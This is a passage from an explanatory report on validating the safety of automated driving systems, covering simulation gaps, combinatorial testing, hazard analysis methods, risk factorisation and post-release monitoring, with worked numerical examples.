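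An inaccurate traffic model is less of a problem for finding failures than for estimating how often they happen. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that their method can still identify dangerous scenarios with such a model. That is reasonable, because an engineer can fix the fault that appeared at the roundabout without knowing how often vehicles edge into it. But a poor model can still lead engineers to misjudge which failures matter most, or exclude the behaviour that would trigger one.

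### Conditions that the simulator leaves out

Reweighting can't account for conditions that the simulator never generates. Feng and colleagues varied road layouts and vehicle movements, but not the weather. The test of Autoware assumed daytime and sunny or cloudy skies. In both the simulation and the track test, the researchers also gave Autoware the true positions of all vehicles, so it never had to detect anything. Its estimated crash rate therefore excludes crashes caused by a failure to detect an object.

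Simulating the sensors is possible but slow. O'Kelly and colleagues generated camera images for one of their two driving systems, and those simulations ran about 15 times slower. An end-to-end system, in which a single neural network turns sensor data into driving commands, may require simulated sensors because it has no separate stage that could take a list of objects instead. The practitioners in Song and colleagues' review gave a rating of 4.2 out of 5 to the question of how to validate simulators and manage their differences from reality.

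Testing takes less computation without rendering camera images, if random errors are added directly to the list of detected objects, as in adaptive stress testing. The result then depends on how the simulator models those errors over time. Suppose that a detector misses a lorry in one image out of 100, and that the simulator treats each miss as independent. Missing the lorry in ten images in a row then has a probability of one in 10²⁰, so a search for likely failures would never find it. On the road, a low sun behind a pale lorry could hide it in all ten images.

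## When testing is enough, and what is needed when it is not

Covering arrays, road miles and simulation all leave some combinations of conditions untested, but testing can still be adequate. Engineers don't need to test a bridge with every possible arrangement of lorries, because a bridge that holds the heaviest load will also hold lighter ones. Testing an automated driving system could be enough if its performance in the tested combinations similarly showed that it would be safe in the untested ones.

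### The argument against testing alone

The argument has four premises:

1. The system's response depends on conditions jointly, so tests of each condition alone don't settle how it handles them together.
2. There are more combinations than anyone can test.
3. The untested combinations may together carry an unacceptable risk.
4. If the system is a black box, its behaviour in tested combinations gives no ground for predicting its behaviour in untested ones.

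If all of these hold, no practical set of tests can show that the system is safe enough. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) make part of this argument in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*. They expect hazardous behaviour in realistic surroundings to come mainly from "complex and rare co-occurrences". They think analysis may cover enough of these where engineers understand how the system works. If the system is a black box, they suggest that brute-force testing may be the only way to prepare for a "perfect storm" of conditions, but the number of combinations limits how many of them such testing can cover.

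Complex combinations of conditions matter less in a system whose behavior depends mostly on a few conditions and simple interactions. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) assumes that most systems are like this, which statisticians call the sparsity of effects. The paper also shows how easily engineers can overlook an interaction. In its artificial example, a team measures how far away a sensor detects a vehicle that partly blocks the lane, varying the vehicle's position, its angle, the test car's speed and the rain. The angle seems not to matter in 100 runs that change one condition at a time, but it clearly does in 96 runs that cover all 16 combinations of settings. The one-at-a-time runs missed the effect because they changed the angle only at low speed, and the formula used to generate the data gives the angle a large effect at high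 speed and none at low speed.

The number of combinations depends on the operational design domain. Suppose a shuttle drives one fixed route, and ten yes-or-no conditions describe everything that affects it, giving 1,024 combinations. If each simulation takes a minute, 1,000 computers could run every combination 300 times in about five hours. If the shuttle never failed in these runs, we could be 95% confident that its chance of failure in any given combination is below 1%. That limit may be good enough for a combination the shuttle meets once a year, but not for one it meets every morning.

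A record of representative driving is better evidence of the risk from untested combinations than a count of them, because most may be harmless. A low total failure rate limits the risk from all combinations, including those nobody has identified, and the share of events seen only once suggests how much of the remaining risk is undiscovered.

A random sample of miles can support an estimate of a black box's total failure rate, just as a pollster can estimate an election result from a random sample without knowing how any voter decides. It can't support a prediction about one particular untested combination of conditions unless testers also assume something about how behaviour varies between situations. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) identifies a common assumption, smoothness, which means that a slight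 change in the conditions changes the behaviour only slightly. If it holds, a passed test is also evidence about similar situations. The paper warns that testers can't easily assume smoothness of learned perception, which can treat similar inputs inconsistently.

### When tests are enough

Each way in which a premise can fail gives a circumstance in which testing may suffice, though other requirements come with it.

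| Circumstance | What else must be true |
| --- | --- |
| The acceptance criterion concerns only the total failure rate | The test miles represent future driving, the software and the domain stay the same, and the target is within reach of the mileage |
| A narrow domain has few relevant conditions | The list of conditions is complete, and the tests reproduce them faithfully and often enough |
| Failures need no more than *t* conditions | As above, with a covering array of strength *t* |
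| Passing hard tests implies passing easier ones | The system behaves consistently as situations become easier |

The amount of testing needed depends on the target failure rate. Werling and colleagues mention a lane-keeping assistant with a supervising driver, for which one failure in 1,000 hours might be acceptable. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 3,000 hours without a failure, which ten cars driving ten hours a day could complete in a month. For an automated driving system, *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) puts the required level at about one failure in 100 million hours. Demonstrating that would take 300 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving ten hours a day would need 27 years, which is longer than any software release stays in use.

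A criterion based on the total rate also does not account for who bears the risk. ISO requires that no known scenario pose an unreasonable risk to particular road users, so a fleet with a very low crash rate could still fail that requirement because of how it behaves around school buses.

### Letting hard cases stand for easy ones

Li and colleagues examine when a few well-chosen hard tests can support conclusions about many easier situations. In one of their basic scenarios, a car is about to merge into a main road. Another car is approaching on that road at the speed limit, and a third vehicle is stopped beyond the merge point. The merging car can wait, or it can go ahead if it reaches the merge point before the approaching car and can then stop short of the stationary vehicle.

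Suppose the merging car is 10 metres from the merge point and moving at 5 metres per second. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it arrives after 1.5 seconds, travelling at 8.1 metres per second. An approaching car travelling at 15 metres per second must start at least 23 metres from the merge point. If the merging car then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the stationary vehicle must be at least 8.1 metres beyond the merge point. These figures ignore the vehicles' lengths. With both distances at their limits, merging is only just possible, so this is the hardest fair test. Larger distances make the task easier, because any manoeuvre that was safe at the limits is still safe.

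Many test generators don't check whether a test is fair. Li and colleagues cite an analysis that attributed 151 of 192 crashes produced by a tool called AV-Fuzzer to the other vehicles. Tests can also be too easy. If two cars approach a merge point at the same speed and can collide only within 5 metres of it, a car that ignores all traffic will pass whenever their distances from it differ by more than 10 metres.

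To generalise from the hardest fair test, a tester must assume that the system is rational, meaning that if it passes a test, it also passes every less critical one. Two further properties reduce the number of tests. A system is determinate if, restarted at any point in a manoeuvre, it would continue as it did the first time. One successful test then covers every state along the way. Its braking and acceleration are monotone if, for example, a car that starts braking at a higher speed is never slower after the same distance than one that starts at a lower speed. Tests at a few starting speeds can then cover the speeds in between.

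Li and colleagues checked eight openly available driving systems in simulation. Five were not rational, including all four end-to-end systems. In the types of scenario where such failures appeared, the systems crashed in 1.7% to 7.3% of tests despite having passed harder ones. None of the eight was determinate when accelerating, and only one was when braking. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it started braking at 27.5 metres per second than when it had already slowed to that speed while braking from 30. Carla's driving system got through a tight junction safely from a starting speed of 5 metres per second. When the researchers restarted it from a point on that run, with the same speed and distances, it accelerated less and hit the approaching car.

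These failure rates don't apply to commercial taxis, which run different software, but anyone who generalises from hard tests to easier ones relies on the same properties. Testing alone is a poor way to establish them. A tester would need about 175 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing an irrational failure that occurs in 1.7% of tests, and many of those would be the easier tests that rationality was supposed to make unnecessary. Li and colleagues therefore want developers to build these properties in, for example by using a fixed rule to compute each step of a manoeuvre from the current state. They find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee rationality by design in an end-to-end system.

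Even for a rational system, testing would not settle many combinations. The ordering from hard to easy covers distances and speeds in traffic that obeys the rules, on roads without temporary construction sites. Combinations such as a damp road, a pale lorry and a low sun have no comparable ordering.

### Listing hazards methodically

Since tests can't cover every combination of conditions, engineers need a way to decide which ones to try. System-theoretic process analysis, which Leveson developed, treats a vehicle as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (Graubohm, Loba and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a driverless car.

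The analysts start with a loss, such as an injury, and a hazard that could lead to it, here driving too close to a pedestrian. They draw a diagram of the controllers, sensors and actuators. For each command, they ask what would happen if the controller didn't give it, gave it wrongly, gave it too early or too late, kept it up for too long or stopped it too soon. They then describe how each unsafe command could come about. Graubohm and colleagues added a final step, looking for conditions on the road that could cause it.

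For this one hazard, the analysis identified 12 unsafe commands and 103 scenarios that could end in a loss. The researchers set aside 48 of these scenarios, mostly because they involved faults such as a failed control unit, and linked the other 55 to 18 triggering conditions. Low sun, for example, can blind a sensor, so the car reacts too late to a person in its path. Some scenarios had up to 14 possible triggering conditions. The analysis lists these conditions singly, but those that can cause the same unsafe command are good candidates for testing together, and 14 conditions form only 91 pairs.

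The method can't make up for a hazardous behaviour missed at the start. Graubohm and colleagues considered two such behaviours, failing to stop for a pedestrian in the lane and steering out of the lane towards one. If they had overlooked the steering, every later step would have missed the unsafe commands behind it. They left out two unsafe commands that involved errors by a remote operator, because such errors need their own analysis. Waymo's failure in Austin in January 2026, which followed a remote assistant's wrong answer, shows why that analysis matters.

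The method in *Systematizing the Unusual* (Czarnecki, 2026) starts from the road instead of the vehicle. It combines an ontology, a structured vocabulary of everything in the road environment, with guidewords such as "unsecured", "illegal" and "exploding". Pairing "exploding" with "manhole" gives a hazard that few engineers would think of, yet New York's fire department responded to nearly 4,000 manhole explosions between 2009 and 2018. Analysts discard implausible pairs, study the causes and effects of the rest, and search for public recordings of them. They add the further hazards they find in the recordings to the vocabulary and the list of hazards.

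The catalogue now has 347 hazardous conditions, with 893 videos and 344 images. It also records which conditions occur together. In one video from Ontario, a lorry's tyre bursts and the lorry veers towards oncoming traffic. Czarnecki's annotation lists 11 hazardous conditions within four seconds, including a dust cloud, loose debris and another driver's emergency manoeuvre. Most of them result from the burst tyre, but an automated car nearby would have to cope with them together.

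The catalogue can't be used to estimate how often events occur, because people share striking videos more readily than dull ones. Most of the recordings also show hazards to human drivers, so they are of little use for finding weaknesses that only automated systems have, such as a software release misjudging a waiting car. System-theoretic process analysis is better suited to finding those weaknesses, and Czarnecki recommends using the two methods to complement each other.

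### Whether experts miss combinations too

One objection is that experts will miss the same combinations as testers. Neurohr and colleagues agree that experts lack the "combinatorial power" to explore every possibility. Czarnecki's results also support the objection. Even with help from the language models GPT-4 and GPT-5, the first systematic pass through guidewords and vocabulary produced only about 100 of the 347 conditions, and the other 250 or so came from recordings.

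The objection refutes any claim that an expert list is complete, but the list is still useful because experts and tests tend to miss different things. An expert can name the exploding manhole before any test car encounters one, and a test can reveal a reaction to a harmless shadow that no expert would predict. The recordings show that a second source of evidence can more than triple the length of a list.

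Engineers can also estimate how many combinations they have missed. Suppose two teams work separately, one listing 60 combinations and the other 50, with 30 on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's combinations. If it has also found half of all combinations, there are about 100 in total, and the two teams together have found 80. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to think of the obvious cases. Analysts could check Czarnecki's catalogue in a similar way, by counting how many recordings in a new set show a condition that isn't in it.

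### Splitting risk into factors

Once engineers have identified a hazard, they can measure its risk in separate factors, as with the lorries standing across the road. An example in ISO 21448 uses four:

rate of harm = rate of hazardous behaviour × P(dangerous situation, given the behaviour) × P(nobody averts it, given the situation) × P(injury, given that nobody averts it).

Putze and colleagues object that each probability should depend on everything earlier in the chain, not only on the step just before. They also point out that several chains can lead to the same harm. Their own bound, mentioned earlier, adds up all known chains. Each chain starts with the triggering condition *T*, followed by the hazardous behaviour *B*, the hazardous event *E* and the harm *H*:

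P(*H*) ≤ Σ P(*T*) × P(*B*, given *T*) × P(*E*, given *B* and *T*) × P(*H*, given *E*, *B* and *T*).

Putze and colleagues use the example of ice plates on a lorry's roof, to which the following invented figures apply.

| Step | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| The car comes up behind a lorry with ice on its roof | 1 in 1,000 per hour |
| It follows too closely | 1 in 5 |
| Ice falls | 1 in 500 |
| The ice injures someone in the car | 1 in 20 |

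Multiplying these gives one injury in 50 million hours. But suppose the last figure comes from all cases of falling ice, including many in which the car had kept its distance. For a car that is too close, the chance of injury might be 1 in 2. The rate would then be one injury in 5 million hours, ten times as high. A company with a limit of one injury in 10 million hours would wrongly conclude from the first calculation that it was within that limit.

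The car might also swerve to avoid the ice and hit a vehicle in the next lane. If ice falls in front of the car once in 500,000 hours, the car swerves half the time, and one swerve in ten injures someone, this chain adds one injury in 10 million hours. The total rises to one in 3.3 million hours, which still leaves out any chain that nobody has identified.

### Evidence about components

Vaicenavicius and colleagues show how much such a division can reduce the driving needed. In their simplified example, a car on a straight road must brake for stationary obstacles, and the aim is to show with 90% confidence that it hits fewer than one per million km. Testers can do this by showing that there is less than one obstacle per 1,000 km and that the car's perception system fails for fewer than one obstacle in 1,000. If both true figures are half these limits, about 15,900 perception tests and records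 from 26,500 km of road give an 80% chance of establishing each limit. Testing by driving alone would require 2.3 million km without a collision, which the car would have only a 56% chance of achieving.

The calculation doesn't assume that perception errors are independent. The earlier detector, which misses a lorry in one image out of 100, has a chance of missing it in ten images in a row that ranges from one in 10²⁰, if the misses are independent, to one in 100, if they always coincide. Vaicenavicius and colleagues use the pessimistic figure to argue that a system is safe and the optimistic one to argue that it is unsafe. If neither argument succeeds, engineers need to find out how the errors depend on each other.

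Werling and colleagues give an example in which independence between sensors greatly reduces the testing needed. A car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect the person. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. If their misses are independent, the estimated chance that the car fails to brake is about 1 in 91,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the car as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops, or 100 times as many encounters.

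A rare combination of conditions can undo this saving. Suppose that in one encounter out of 10,000, heavy spray and a dark background blind two sensors at once. The car then fails at least nine times as often as estimated, but there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 encounters include no such case. Werling and colleagues therefore model shared causes of failure explicitly, train the sensors' networks on separate data, and use test tracks to create conditions that rarely occur in ordinary driving.

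### Restricting where and when the system drives

According to Werling and colleagues, the most effective way to reduce a risk is usually to change what the product does. BMW's first level 3 system drives only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in 20 metres from 60 km/h and in 93 metres from 130 km/h, so the lower speed leaves far more room to recover from a late detection. Werling and colleagues use a simplified version of the system as an example, in which the driver also has to take over in rain, before roadworks and before leaving the motorway.

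Excluding a condition removes every combination that contains it, including those that nobody has thought of. In the earlier example of ice, low sun and heavy traffic, engineers who only suspect that ice is dangerous can rule out all icy driving. That excludes 1% of driving time, instead of the thousandth or less when all three coincide, but it also prevents failures from unknown combinations that involve ice.

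A restriction works only if someone recognises the excluded condition in time. Waymo's limits on flooded roads and closed freeway lanes, for example, depended on knowing where the flooding or closures would be. The car also needs a safe way to stop driving at the edge of its domain. A level 3 car can ask its driver to take over, but a driverless taxi may have to stop in traffic. Restrictions can also increase exposure to other conditions. Putze and colleagues note that a system limited to traffic jams will have a lorry in front of it more often. If the company has promised to be safer than human drivers, a restriction may also raise the standard it has to meet, because people may have fewer serious crashes in the restricted domain too.

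### Monitoring on board and after release

An on-board monitor checks for dangerous states, whatever their cause. In BMW's car, each sensor channel supplies its own safety limits. If the car's current state violates the limits from two or more channels, the system switches to a fallback path. This can protect against a combination of conditions that nobody predicted, as long as the monitor still works under those conditions.

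A monitor that catches 99% of hazardous behaviour in tests cuts the risk a hundredfold if it performs equally well in all conditions. But if a tenth of the dangerous situations also disable the monitor, the risk falls only about ninefold. The fallback can also fail for the same reason as the original system. Werling and colleagues describe a car that loses steering control on a slippery road, which also prevents it from braking fast enough. A monitor that reacts too readily can also cause a rear-end collision by triggering unnecessary braking.

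Monitoring has to continue after release because conditions on the road change. Neurohr and colleagues mention new kinds of vehicle, new traffic rules and changes in how people drive around automated cars, any of which can leave gaps in a set of scenarios that was once complete. Werling and colleagues propose comparing the behaviour of the fleet and its surroundings with the safety model, and switching the system off on particular stretches of road if necessary.

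The value of monitoring depends on how quickly the company acts. Suppose a combination causes hazardous behaviour once per 10 million miles, and the fleet drives 4 million miles a week. After the first event, the company should expect 1.6 more events if a repair takes four weeks, but only 0.06 if it can keep its cars away from the combination within a day. Neither response prevents the first event, so relying on monitoring to find such combinations is reasonable only if that event is likely to be a near miss that the company will notice, rather than a death.
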